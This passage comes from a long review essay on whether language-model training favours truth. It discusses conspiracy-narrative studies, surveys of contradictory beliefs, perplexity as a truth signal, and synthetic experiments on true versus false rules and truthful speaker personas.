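Word counts show little about how a story is structured. *An automated pipeline for the discovery of conspiracy and conspiracy theory narrative* (Tangherlini, Shahsavari and colleagues, 2020) compares a false conspiracy theory, Pizzagate, with a real conspiracy, Bridgegate. Pizzagate was the 2016 theory that Hillary Clinton was involved in a child-trafficking ring run from a Washington pizza restaurant. In Bridgegate, in 2013, allies of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, closed lanes leading to a busy bridge to punish a mayor who had refused to endorse him.

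The Pizzagate corpus consisted of 17,498 forum posts, and the Bridgegate corpus of 385 news reports. For each corpus, a program extracted statements about who did what to whom and combined them into a network of people, places and things. The researchers checked the networks against *New York Times* diagrams of the two affairs, after annotators had filled in or tidied the diagrams' labels. The program recovered about 83% of the relationships in each diagram.

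The Pizzagate network linked four otherwise largely unrelated areas: Democratic politics, Clinton's campaign chairman John Podesta and his brother, casual dining, and child trafficking with satanism. The connections among them ran through WikiLeaks, which had published Podesta's hacked emails. When the researchers removed the links involving WikiLeaks and the emails, the network split into separate pieces. The Bridgegate network involved New Jersey politicians who had dealings with one another long before the lane closures. It stayed in one piece when the researchers removed Bridget Kelly, one of the central figures, and they did not find any small set of nodes whose removal would break it up.

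The whole Pizzagate story depends on one strained reading of some emails published by WikiLeaks. That matters to someone judging whether the story is true, but much less to a model predicting text. Nobody removes WikiLeaks from the training text, and a model can learn a link that appears in thousands of posts even if the link has no basis.

Pizzagate, the false story, may have been easier to predict than Bridgegate in one respect. All its characters appeared within about a month, while new ones kept entering the Bridgegate story for nearly six years as reporters and courts uncovered more. People who make up a story can stop adding characters, but anyone reporting a real event has to include the new people they learn were involved.

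Tangherlini and colleagues warn against generalizing from two cases. The cases also differ in the kind of writing as well as the subject. The Pizzagate texts were forum posts, which are often fragmentary, while the Bridgegate texts were news reports, which identify the people involved. The program extracted 5,855 relationships from the Bridgegate reports and only 749 from the Pizzagate posts, although the posts contained twice as many sentences. Separating the effect of the subject from that of the kind of writing would require forum posts about real conspiracies or long articles promoting false ones.

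### Whether believers contradict themselves

The best-known evidence against logical consistency comes from surveys. Wood, Douglas and Sutton, in *Dead and Alive* (2012), asked 137 British students how far they agreed with several theories about Princess Diana's death. Students who believed more strongly that she had faked it also tended to believe more strongly that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her, with a correlation of 0.25. In a second sample of 102 students, belief that Osama bin Laden was still alive had a correlation of 0.21 with belief that he had died before the American raid on his compound.

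The researchers attributed this to a more general belief that the authorities were hiding something about the raid. Students who held that belief tended to find both theories more believable. When the researchers controlled for it, belief in one theory no longer predicted belief in the other. On this account, distrust of the official story links the theories in a belief system, even when they contradict one another.

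But a positive correlation does not require anyone to believe both theories. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, had already criticized the 2012 study, and van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested another explanation. For example, 100 people might rate two theories on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Eighty reject both and answer 1 and 1, ten lean toward the first and answer 4 and 2, and ten lean toward the second and answer 2 and 4. Nobody agrees with both theories, but the correlation is 0.52 because the skeptics give both the same low answer.

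Van Prooijen and colleagues found this pattern in four studies with 7,641 participants in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The overall correlation between belief in contradictory theories was 0.40. Among people who rejected the official account of an event, it was −0.13, and −0.25 for pairs of theories that would require a person to be both dead and alive. Some pairs were still positively correlated in this group. In the Dutch sample, people who rejected the official account of climate change were more likely to agree that it does not exist if they also agreed that it exists but has natural causes (0.33).

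Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026) continued the dispute in *Still very much dead and alive*, a reanalysis of eight studies with 8,590 participants, including van Prooijen's four. They argue that correlations are the wrong measure, and instead convert each person's answers into probabilities. If two theories cannot both be true, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, and a higher total counts as incoherent. For example, someone can reasonably give a 50% chance each to having left their keys in the door and in the kitchen, but not 90% each.

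By this measure, 58% of people with a strong general tendency to believe in conspiracies were incoherent on at least one pair of theories, compared with 11% of other people. These percentages depend heavily on how answers are converted to numbers. On a five-point scale, an answer of 4 becomes 0.75 and the midpoint becomes 0.5, so someone who leans toward one theory and has no opinion on the other scores 1.25 and counts as incoherent. Van Prooijen's team had counted only people who endorsed both theories, and found fewer than 3% on average.

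In a second experiment, Miani and colleagues avoided the conversion by asking directly for the probability of each explanation. They gave 469 Americans invented stories, such as one about a missing eight-year-old skier. People more prone to conspiracy beliefs were again more likely to give incoherent answers. The link was stronger for conspiracies, but it also held for innocent explanations, such as a fall from a cliff or an avalanche, so part of the incoherence seems to be a general weakness in handling rival explanations.

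Many believers, then, probably consider several incompatible theories possible, while few firmly believe two at once. This kind of inconsistency adds little to a language model's prediction loss. Suppose the writer of a page has already called the official account of Diana's death a lie, and four rival accounts are equally common on such pages. Identifying the one the writer prefers takes 2 bits. The accusation of a cover-up adds almost nothing to the loss, because all four accounts include it.

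### Loss on true and false claims

Some studies measure how predictable texts are, usually as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of a language model's average loss in bits. A loss of 3 bits per word means a perplexity of 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely words.

Early results seemed to support the claim that text prediction favors the truth. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) proposes that false claims will have higher perplexity than true ones if a model first reads relevant evidence, because true claims share more words with the evidence. *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity* (2021) reports this difference between claims that Wikipedia supports and claims that it does not. "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 97 (about 6.6 bits per word), and "All dogs speak English fluently" had a perplexity of 328 (about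 8.4 bits per word).

But hardly anyone writes that dogs speak English, so this example shows only that an absurd sentence is improbable. A popular misconception would be a fairer test. The result also depends on which evidence someone chooses to give the model. If the model were first given pages from a conspiracy site, the same overlap of words would presumably lower the perplexity of the conspiracy theory.

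Later work deliberately looks for probable falsehoods. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes a way to make false statements by replacing a detail in a true one, then using a model's own perplexity scores to select plausible versions. The procedure skips any fact whose true version is not among the model's most probable candidates, on the grounds that the model has not learned it. This is sensible for studying what models have learned, but it drops the facts whose true version ranks lowest against the false alternatives, so the remaining statements would exaggerate any tendency of models to assign higher probability to the truth.

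Low perplexity does not indicate accuracy in text that models write themselves. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models trained using a method that protects the privacy of individual records. On science topics from Wikipedia, the private models often wrote text with lower perplexity, but the ordinary models were more accurate.

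Averaging may explain part of this. If a false date in a 300-word passage takes 5 more bits to encode than the true one, the perplexity of the whole passage rises by only about 1%. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) cites a similar problem with long prompts, where models often fail to retrieve a fact from the middle of a document despite having low perplexity on the document as a whole.

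A better design compares two passages that differ only in the disputed claim. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) applies this design to BrainBench, a set of neuroscience abstracts paired with altered versions, and counts the version with lower perplexity as the model's choice. Most of the wording is the same in both versions, so its effect on perplexity largely cancels out.

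True statements can also be hard to predict because they are new. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) uses the perplexity of a paper's abstract to measure how surprising the paper is. A correct discovery that overturns accepted opinion should therefore have a higher loss than a text repeating the mistaken opinion, at least until other people repeat the discovery.

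### Which falsehoods meet the premise

Absurd claims and one-off fabrications do not meet the premise because, even when they are consistent, nothing in the training text makes their wording likely. Popular misconceptions meet it most easily, since the sentence only needs to appear often enough in the training text, and a single sentence leaves little room for inconsistency.

Conspiracy theories are partly coherent as texts. Their vocabulary and their accusation of a cover-up recur from one subject to another, and a single theory such as Pizzagate can involve the same set of people throughout. But the theories do not form one consistent system, and their pages stray from topic to topic. A model can therefore learn the genre easily but must learn many of the specific claims one at a time.

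The claim that pseudoscience is coherent as text rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Astrology has explicit rules, so its texts ought to be more predictable than conspiracy theories, but none of these studies examines astrology separately. The nearest material is in LOCO, where the keyword "flat earth" returned 605 pages from conspiracy sites and "GMO" (genetically modified organisms) returned 620. These pages may resemble other conspiracy pages more than horoscopes, because fears about modified crops, for instance, do not come with a rule for generating the next claim.

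Researchers could also use LOCO to test directly whether the low cohesion that Miani, Hills and Bangerter found matters for prediction as well as for human readers. They could measure a base model's loss on conspiracy and mainstream pages about the same event, first with each paragraph alone and then with the preceding paragraphs included. If the earlier paragraphs reduced the loss less on conspiracy pages, the low cohesion would matter for prediction too.

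## Training small models on true and false rules

True and false claims on the web also differ in style, subject and frequency, so it is hard to tell why a model trained on web pages prefers one answer to another. An experimenter can separate these influences by writing all of a model's training text. Krestnikov has taken this approach furthest, and in the main experiment trains models on solved mathematics problems. Half of the solutions are wrong, and nothing in the text marks which ones.

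### Every problem solved twice

A program generates 5,000 problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and writes worked solutions. Every problem appears twice in the training text, once with its correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format. Krestnikov builds two such corpora. In one, each wrong solution contains a new error at a random step. In the other, all wrong solutions to problems of one type follow the same false rule.

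The simplified examples below show the difference. Their false rule is the algebra rule mentioned earlier, which multiplies only the first term in a bracket.

| Problem | Correct solution | Random slip | False rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(x + 6) = 30 | 3x + 18 = 30, 3x = 12, x = 4 | 3x + 18 = 30, 3x = 15, x = 5 | 3x + 6 = 30, 3x = 24, x = 8 |
| 5(x + 10) = 60 | 5x + 50 = 60, 5x = 10, x = 2 | 5x + 50 = 60, 5x = 10, x = 3 | 5x + 10 = 60, 5x = 50, x = 10 |

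Anyone who has studied the last column can work out that the false rule gives x = 8 for 2(x + 4) = 20, but couldn't predict the next random error.

The main models have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameters start at random values, so the models have no earlier knowledge of mathematics that could favor the correct solutions. The text contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions and no source cues. Any preference must therefore come from the solutions themselves and from how the model learns them.

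### Pair accuracy and aggregate share

Krestnikov measures the models' preference in two ways, and most of the results look quite different depending on which one we use.

For each problem in a large set, the program computes the model's loss on the correct solution and on one wrong solution. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems for which the correct solution has the lower loss.

The aggregate share compares the correct solution with all its rivals together. The program lists every wrong solution that the generator could have produced for the problem, adds up the probabilities that the model gives them, and computes

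share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong solutions)

Suppose the generator could have produced ten wrong solutions to a problem, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4 and each wrong one 0.06. The correct solution is more probable than any single wrong one, so the problem counts as a success for pair accuracy whichever wrong solution the program picks. A model that did this on every problem would get a perfect score for pair accuracy, but its share would be only 40%, because the wrong solutions have a total probability of 0.6.

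A model that copies the frequencies in the text has a share of 50% in both corpora, because half of the solutions are correct. This baseline is exact for Krestnikov's measurements of the share, which use problems from the training text. As explained earlier, the same model's pair accuracy would be close to 100% with random slips and about 50% with one false rule. We therefore need a share above 50%, not just high pair accuracy, to conclude that a model favors the truth more than its training text does.

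### Random slips and a single false rule

With random slips, the model with 86 million parameters has a pair accuracy of 87.4% and a share of 59.0%. With a single false rule, its share is 48.8%, and its pair accuracy is 51% in an earlier version of the study. As the objection from coherent falsehoods predicts, the model favors the truth when the errors are unpredictable but not when they follow a rule.

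The 59.0% share is the study's best evidence for the probability version of the truth-favoring claim, since a model that only copied frequencies would have a share of 50%. The effect is modest, with odds of about 1.4 to 1 for the correct solution over all the wrong ones combined, whereas the pair accuracy of 87.4% suggests odds closer to 7 to 1.

Part of the effect could also come from how the share is calculated. Among wrong solutions, it counts only those the generator could have written. A model that has learned that errors are unpredictable may put some probability on strings the generator could not have written, and the calculation leaves that probability out. If the model gave the correct solution a probability of exactly 0.5, it would need to put only about 0.15 on such strings for the share to reach 59%.

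The effect of model size is also ambiguous. In the earlier version, pair accuracy with random slips rose from 65% at 3.5 million parameters to 85% at 86 million. Larger models may be more truthful, or they may only be better at copying frequencies, since a perfect copier would score near 100%.

The contrast between random slips and a false rule holds up well when the experiment is varied. A false rule changes about three steps of a solution on average, while a random slip changes one, so Krestnikov also tested random errors that changed equally many steps. In a simpler set-up where each problem appears only once, solved either correctly or wrongly, the smallest model's pair accuracy was 74.5% with these errors, compared with 79.5% for single slips and 47.2% for the false rule. A model with a different architecture, based on the open model Qwen3, scored 86.8% with random slips and 50.6% with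 the false rule.

Correct solutions may also have a small advantage that does not depend on competition between true and false answers. In one exploratory test, models trained only on wrong solutions still preferred the correct solution in 54% to 60% of pairs. Krestnikov suggests that correct derivations may be more regular as text, for example because they contain simpler numbers, or that some difference in format or length remains. The wrong solutions may also have taught mostly true rules, since a solution with one mistake is correct in its other steps. Much human error may be similar, as a historian who gets one date wrong usually gets the surrounding events right.

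The models' own solutions are relevant to the assertion version of the claim. Krestnikov had each model solve 500 problems, always choosing the most probable next token, and checked the solutions with algebra software. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random slips solved 52.8% of the problems, and models trained with the false rule solved 35.6%. The gap was 10 percentage points for the smallest models and 17 for the largest. These scores depend on ability as well as preference. The largest models trained with random slips got 79.5% of the derivatives right but none of the multi-step arithmetic, even though such models can often pick a correct arithmetic solution over a wrong one.

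A consistent false rule doesn't always do as well as the truth. Models partly filtered out one of the corruptions that Krestnikov tried, even though a single rule produced it. One plausible reason is that a rule can be short to state but hard for a small network to compute. In other cases the false rule may be easier to compute. The smallest models slightly favored it, with a pair accuracy for the truth of about 43%, and Krestnikov notes that some of the false rules drop terms, so their solutions are simpler to write.

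### Several false rules at once

Believers in a falsehood often disagree about the details, as the rival theories about Princess Diana's death show. Krestnikov tested a simple version of this disagreement by giving each type of problem several false rules and choosing one at random for each wrong solution. Pair accuracy was 47% with one false rule and 79% with two. In the earlier version, it kept rising as rules were added, reaching 88% with ten.

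Despite this jump, the aggregate share stays near 48%, so the models still give slightly more than half of the probability to false solutions. The earlier version nevertheless treats the jump as its most revealing result. According to that version, a second rule makes the false system less compact because the model now has to store which rule applies to which problem, so the model favors true solutions again.

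Copying the frequencies in the training text explains both numbers. With two false rules, the correct solution makes up half of the text and each false solution a quarter. The correct solution is twice as common as either false one, so the model should prefer it in most pairs, although the two false solutions together are equally common.

| Errors | Pair accuracy of a pure copier | Share of a pure copier | Pair accuracy in the experiments | Share in the experiments |
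|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | near 100% | 50% | 87.4% | 59.0% |
| One false rule | about 50% | 50% | about 50% | 48.8% |
| Two false rules | near 100% | 50% | 79% | near 48% |

The description-length argument leads to the same conclusion when we apply it carefully. In the earlier hypothetical corpus, a false rule took 200 bits to store and saved 4 bits on each false answer. Two false rules take 400 bits, and recording which one applies takes 1 bit per false answer, so the pair saves 3 bits each time. After 134 false answers, the two rules have saved more bits than they take to store. An ideal learner would therefore learn both false rules and still expect a false answer half of the time.

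The jump in pair accuracy still matters for a user who sees only the most probable answer. A conspiracy theory with many rival versions should be less likely to be that answer than a misconception with a standard wording. But the rival versions usually share a central claim, such as a cover-up, and they count as a single answer on that claim.

But copying frequencies does not explain every result. The earlier version includes an invented world of 50 animals, plants, minerals and potions, described in ordinary English, with 15 rules such as that a crystal hotter than 150 degrees glows brightly. With two false alternatives for each rule, the models preferred the true outcome in only 39.8% of pairs, although it was twice as common as either alternative. Krestnikov suggests that the two alternatives compete with the truth together, but that should not matter when each pair includes only one of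 them. Even with 16 alternatives, pair accuracy was just 60%. The wording of the outcomes probably matters too. These tests used only the smallest model.

### When one answer is more common

A 50/50 split is rare outside the laboratory. When Krestnikov changed the proportions, the models preferred a single false rule once it had a majority. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when the mix was 40% correct and 60% false, and in 90% when it was 20% correct and 80% false. These results fit well with Hargadon's worry that the louder side wins on contested questions, provided that side repeats one consistent story.

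When the errors were random, however, the models preferred correct solutions in 67% of pairs, even when those solutions made up only 10% of the text. The earlier version concludes that compressibility can override frequency, but frequency could also explain the result. If the other 90% is spread evenly over more than nine wrong solutions, each of them is less common than the correct one. We would need the aggregate share at this ratio to know whether the models assigned the correct solution a probability above 10%.

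In both cases the models' preferences are weaker than copying would produce. A perfect copier would prefer a 60% majority in every pair, rather than in the 72% observed. Small models estimate frequencies imprecisely, so when the majority is modest, they have no clear preference on many individual problems. A better model of the same text would presumably follow the majority more often.

Frequency also matters for ordinary facts, but less consistently. *LMEnt* (2025) presents tools for tracing what a model knows back to its training text. The paper tests a one-billion-parameter model at regular intervals during training and counts how often each question's subject and answer had occurred together. The model recalled frequent facts better than rare ones, but it also forgot some facts that had occurred more than a thousand times in an interval and learned some that had occurred ten times or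 fewer. These results fit the view that a model learns what people repeat, but they cannot separate the effect of truth from that of repetition, because nearly all the repeated answers in such a test are true.

### Swapped names in ordinary text

Mathematics has unusually clear rules, so Krestnikov also used 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. A program replaced their names, dates and numbers in one of two ways. Random replacement put in a different item of the same kind each time, so a paragraph on French history might mention Kumamoto, a Japanese city. Consistent replacement used one fixed list, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models trained on equal parts of original and altered text and then compared 2,000 new pairs.

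The models preferred the original paragraph in about 71% of pairs with random replacements, but in only 46% to 49% with consistent ones. The preference did not grow much with model size. It was strongest for geographical names such as mountains and rivers (82%) and weakest for plain numbers (61%), presumably because geographical names are easier to predict from the surrounding text.

This shows that the contrast is not limited to algebra, but the test makes it very easy for falsehoods to be coherent. Consistent replacement changes the names but leaves nearly all the relations between them intact, so the altered paragraphs describe a world almost as coherent as the real one. Flat-Earth theory, by contrast, conflicts with sunsets, flight times and much else. The 71% for random replacement, meanwhile, is a pair accuracy, and copying frequencies could account for it.

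Krestnikov also trained a larger model on a gigabyte of educational web pages, replacing their mathematics with contradictory problems that made up 8% of the text. In an earlier version of the paper, pair accuracy was 77% with random slips and 47% with a false rule. This is the most realistic test in the study, but nobody can list every wrong continuation of mixed text. The latest version reports only pair accuracy for this test and labels the results descriptive.

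### Tying a false rule to checks

The best theoretical argument for the truth-favoring claim was that a false system conflicts with other text, and each conflict takes extra bits to encode. Krestnikov tested this by adding a check to each problem, such as substituting an equation's solution back into it. The correct solution to 3(x + 6) = 30 is x = 4, and 3(4 + 6) is 30. The false rule gives x = 8, and 3(8 + 6) is 42, so the two sides differ by 12.

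With such checks, models preferred the correct chain of steps in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with about 44% when the program cut off the check. Accuracy varied by problem. In the smallest model, it was 96% on pairs where the check undid a chain of arithmetic, because dividing back after a wrong multiplication tends to give a fraction instead of a whole number. It was 35% for tangent lines, where the check used an approximation, so even correct solutions showed a small error, which hid the larger error from the false rule.

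These results only partly support the argument, because pair accuracy fell as model size increased, from 71% in the smallest models to 64% in the next size tested and 61% in the largest. Krestnikov treats this decline as preliminary, since there were only two runs at the largest size and all the models trained for the same number of steps. The decline is still worth taking seriously, because a model could predict a mismatch once it had learned what produces it. For an equation of the form a(x + b) = c, the false rule always produces a mismatch of b(a − 1), which is 12 in the example above. A model that has learned the false rule well could learn this too, and the failed check would then add little to its loss. Larger models should learn it more easily.

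The checks also did not teach the models to favor the correct rule in general. When Krestnikov gave the same models problems without checks, they rated the correct solution as more likely only 43% of the time. They had learned that a false solution leads to an awkward number when the text goes on to check it. By analogy, a model might find a flat-Earth page harder to predict if it includes a flight timetable, but not if it leaves the timetable out.

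Another test more closely resembled how facts in different documents constrain one another. Krestnikov left the false rule for derivatives in place and added separate, correct problems on related topics such as tangent lines and antiderivatives. When these made up 25% of the text, pair accuracy on derivatives rose from 35% to 56%, but at 50% it fell to 45%. Accuracy on other types of problem hardly changed. Correct problems on one topic can evidently help the smallest model favor the true rule on a related topic, but the effect is weak and inconsistent.

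In further tests, the training text included reports that the false rule's predictions disagreed with observation, and some versions also included a correction. On plain problems afterward, models trained with corrections preferred the correct solution about 49% of the time. A model can learn a regular disagreement between theory and observation as another pattern in the text.

### The withdrawn claims

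An abstract from an earlier version of the study still circulates, and it contains claims that the later results do not support.

The most important of these is the explanation in the abstract, that training favors whichever group of answers has the shorter description and that truth benefits only when errors lack structure. Krestnikov has withdrawn this as the mechanism, partly because of the result for longer false rules mentioned earlier. The direct evidence for it was never strong. In the earlier version, Krestnikov compressed the correct and wrong solutions with gzip, a file-compression program, and found that pair accuracy tended to be higher where the wrong solutions compressed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.68 over nine conditions. But random errors in the invented world had a compression gap twelve times as large as random errors in mathematics, and pair accuracy there was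 only 58%, compared with 80% in mathematics.

The abstract also states that two competing false rules are enough to restore the preference for truth, but the aggregate share stays near 48%, which contradicts this. It further claims that the pattern holds for a billion-parameter model trained on natural text, but the latest version of the paper lists a 490-million-parameter model for the web-text experiment, with two training runs.

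The contrast between random and rule-based errors remains, and the share supports it as well as pair accuracy does. It is uncertain how far this contrast extends to commercial language models. All of the work comes from one author, although the code and the results of each run are public, so others could check them fairly easily. Krestnikov used models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, the largest in this work, to study false rules with a learnable selector, where a model can learn from the problem which of several false rules applies. But these models were trained only on synthetic mathematics. Training on millions of books would give a model many more chances to detect conflicts between a false rule and other material, and also many more cues for keeping the two apart.

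### Other studies of contradictory and wrong answers

Nobody else seems to have repeated these experiments, but several groups have trained models on wrong or conflicting answers for other purposes. Their results fit the contrast between scattered and systematic error.

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) describes models that learn addition by training on their own answers to gradually longer sums. In one test, the researchers took a model that could add numbers of up to 18 digits and trained it on 19-digit sums, replacing some of the answers with random ones. It still performed well when up to 80% of the answers were random. Training the model on its own answers led to worse results than training it on a set with a similar proportion of random errors. A model's mistakes presumably follow patterns, such as mishandling a carry the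 same way each time, and another round of training can reinforce them.

*A Tale of Tails* (2024) reports a similar effect for greatest common divisors. The researchers trained one model on this task, then trained new models on its answers to many more problems, some of which were wrong. The new models never got better than the first one, however long they trained, while models given correct answers kept improving. With fewer than 100 million examples, though, models trained on the machine-made answers were more accurate than those trained on correct ones, perhaps because the machine-made answers were simpler to learn. The experiment shows the effect of systematic errors when the data contain no correct answers to the same problems, so it doesn't test which answers a model would learn if given both.

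In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) used invented people instead of sums, and continued training existing models on short biographies of them. For 1,000 people, the training text included two biographies that disagreed on one point, such as the person's university. Another 1,000 people had only one biography. When completing a sentence about someone with conflicting biographies, the models became less certain in their last few layers and divided probability between the competing answers. Models trained on only one biography of each person continued toward a confident answer. This is roughly what we would expect if the models copied the frequencies in their training text. Because the people were invented, neither of the conflicting answers was true, so the models had no true answer to prefer.

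A model may assign a higher probability to one of two conflicting claims because of how it is written, even when neither is true. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. For each person, five texts in one style gave one set of facts and five in another style gave a different set. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to short statements of each version, which amounts to measuring pair accuracy. The model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel-style version 63.9% of the time, and the well-spelled version a higher probability than the misspelled one 59.5% of the time. The model still favored the newspaper version when the test statements were written in the style of a novel, so it was not just matching their style.

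This gives some support to the claim that text prediction favors the truth. Newspapers are generally more accurate than novels, so a model that gives them more weight has learned a useful rule of thumb without anyone labeling texts as reliable. In a separate family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media also grew with model size.

Li and colleagues then added more biographies, written in a neutral style, that agreed with either the newspaper or the novel version of certain people's lives, and tested the model on other people. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the added texts supported both styles equally, and the model came to prefer the novels when the texts supported them nine to one. It had learned which style tended to agree with the rest of the text, and it applied this to people about whom the rest of the text had no information. If the original preference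 for newspapers arose in the same way, it came from their agreement with other documents. Learning this way would help a model where most documents are right, but would lead it to favor a well-edited falsehood where most documents repeat it.

The experiment began with a model already trained on a large part of the web, so it cannot show directly how the preference first arose. Li and colleagues note that testing this would require controlling the original training data, which was too expensive for them.

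## Experiments on how models learn which sources to trust

A model that has learned which style of writing tends to agree with other documents has partly learned whom to believe. Joshi and colleagues argue that models go further and form a general idea of a truthful speaker. They proposed this to explain why other researchers had found signs of a statement's truth in models' activations, even though nobody had labeled the training text as true or false.

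No writer is right about everything, so to learn to separate truth from falsehood, a model has to connect different sources, such as a doctor who is right about vaccines and an astronomer who is right about eclipses. According to the persona hypothesis, it can do this, but only if truthful speakers share recognizable features, such as formal prose or agreement on certain facts. The model groups these speakers into one persona, infers from the context whether the current speaker belongs to it, and continues the text to match. It could then predict that a speaker will be truthful on topics it has never seen that speaker write about.

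### Predicting truthfulness from the question

If a model infers a persona from the context, its activations should show whether it will answer truthfully before it starts writing. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an open instruction-following model, using questions from TruthfulQA. They recorded Alpaca's activations as it read each question, let it answer, and had an automatic judge label the answer as truthful or not. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from those activations.

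The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, which is better than guessing but far from reliable. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real positives it finds. The score rose as the probe was given more of the question, and it was no better than chance on the standard instruction that came before every question. A probe given the finished answer did only slightly better than one given the question.

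Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe may be detecting something simpler than a truthful speaker, such as the style of the question or a false assumption in it. For example, "Why do Libras make friends so easily?" is the kind of question someone would ask an astrologer. The probe beat chance within five of the six largest categories of questions, so the topic alone does not explain the result. But it did much better on economics than on stereotypes, which could mean that models learn several small groups of truthful speakers instead of one large one.

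### Fine-tuning on true and false answers

In their second test, Joshi and colleagues checked whether truthfulness carries over from one topic to another. They fine-tuned Alpaca, or trained it further on a small set of examples, using 80% of the TruthfulQA questions paired with true answers, and tested it on the other 20%. The questions have almost no facts in common. Learning that blood type does not affect personality does not help a model judge whether one cold day disproves climate change. They also fine-tuned a copy of Alpaca on false answers to the same questions, and two more copies on ordinary questions from the collections TriviaQA and MS MARCO, which rarely have a popular wrong answer.

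| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA (automatic judge) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (human judges) | Truthful on other misconceptions (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Practice at answering questions does not explain the jump from 39% to 74%, since fine-tuning on either set of ordinary questions did not raise the score. The score also rose when Joshi and colleagues held out whole categories, such as misconceptions, from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the questions worked as well as using four fifths. They take this as a sign that Alpaca already had a truthful persona and needed only a few examples to adopt it.

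The results in the last column, on 83 misconceptions from a different benchmark, are less encouraging. Fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points on each figure, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it by 23 points. Outside TruthfulQA, the evidence that falsehood carries over is therefore stronger than the evidence that truth does. Part of the gain within TruthfulQA may also come from models learning to answer "no", which is often correct because many of the questions rest on a false assumption.

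Alpaca had also learned to follow instructions before these tests, so the tests cannot show that predicting text was enough to create either persona. To test this, Joshi and colleagues needed to control all of a model's training data.

### Seven speakers and an unseen operator

They therefore trained small models from scratch on equations. Each equation begins with a symbol for its speaker, then gives two numbers joined by an invented operator, and ends with the answer. Every operator has two rules, one of which the researchers designate as true. For one operator, the true rule is to double the first number and keep the first two digits of the result, so a truthful speaker given 68 and 57 doubles 68 to get 136 and answers 13. The false rule is to add the last digit of the two numbers' sum to the first two digits of the second number, so an untruthful speaker adds 68 and 57 to get 125, then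 adds the 5 to 57 and answers 62.

No speaker is perfectly consistent. The truthful ones use the true rule at least 80% of the time, and the untruthful ones at most 20% of the time. In the main experiment, three speakers use all four operators in the training text, while four others use only the first three operators. The experiment tests which rule the model applies when one of those four speakers uses the fourth operator.

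| Speaker | Operators 1 to 3 in training | Operator 4 in training | Model's tendency on operator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | True rule | True rule | Not tested |
| C | False rule | False rule | Not tested |
| D | False rule | Never seen | False |
| E and F | Mixed | Never seen | Varies between runs |
| G | True rule | Never seen | True |

The model had never seen G use the fourth operator, but it treated G like A and B, whom G resembled on the other three. It likewise treated D like C.

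This worked only because A and B formed a cluster. In a second version of the experiment, A, B and C were each truthful on two of the four operators, with little overlap. The text still contained a true answer for every operator, but no group of speakers was truthful throughout. The model's behavior on the new operator no longer followed a clear pattern. It even gave false answers for G, the most truthful speaker, because the speaker most similar to G used the false rule for that operator.

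Joshi and colleagues also looked at how the model chooses an answer. They trained one set of probes to predict the true answer from the model's activations just before it answered, and another to predict the false one. To keep the task simple, the probes predicted only the first digit on which the two answers differed. For the truthful speaker G, the probes recovered the true digit 100% of the time and the false one 79% of the time. For the untruthful speaker D, they recovered the true digit 93% of the time and the false one 96% of the time. Probes for the answers to unrelated operators did much worse, at 24% to 48%. So the model seems to work out both answers and then pick the one that matches the speaker.

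These results support the truth-favoring claim in one respect. Nobody marked any equation as true, but the model learned to group some speakers together and used this to give true answers in a case it had never seen. If real truthful writers also form a cluster, a model could learn to recognize them and give accurate answers on new subjects.

But the experiment supports the objection just as well, because the model learned the false persona in the same way. "True" and "false" are only the researchers' names for two arbitrary rules. Swapping the names would leave the equations and the trained model unchanged, but we would then describe the same behavior as the spread of falsehood. Nothing in the set-up could make the model prefer the truth, so the experiment can only show how a model learns to tell the two groups apart.

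Joshi and colleagues deliberately chose rules of similar complexity and say they assumed that true and false answers are equally hard to compute. They leave open whether true answers are simpler to model in real text. Any advantage for truth would have to come from such a difference in simplicity, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that the advantage depends on how irregular the errors are.

Real speakers are also less consistent than A and C. A good physicist may believe nonsense about nutrition, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that truthful people do not agree on every fact. The less clearly speakers cluster, the more a model has to learn separately who is right about what.

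They mention another way a model might learn to separate truth from falsehood. A small part of the training text comes from fact-checking sites, which label particular claims true or false. A model could use these verdicts to sort other statements. If that mattered much, it would undercut one part of the claim that text prediction favors the truth, namely that nobody needs to label anything.

### Learning more from a reliable tag

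In the arithmetic experiment, the model learned both rules and chose between them. A source's reliability can also affect how much a model learns from new text, as Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) show in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

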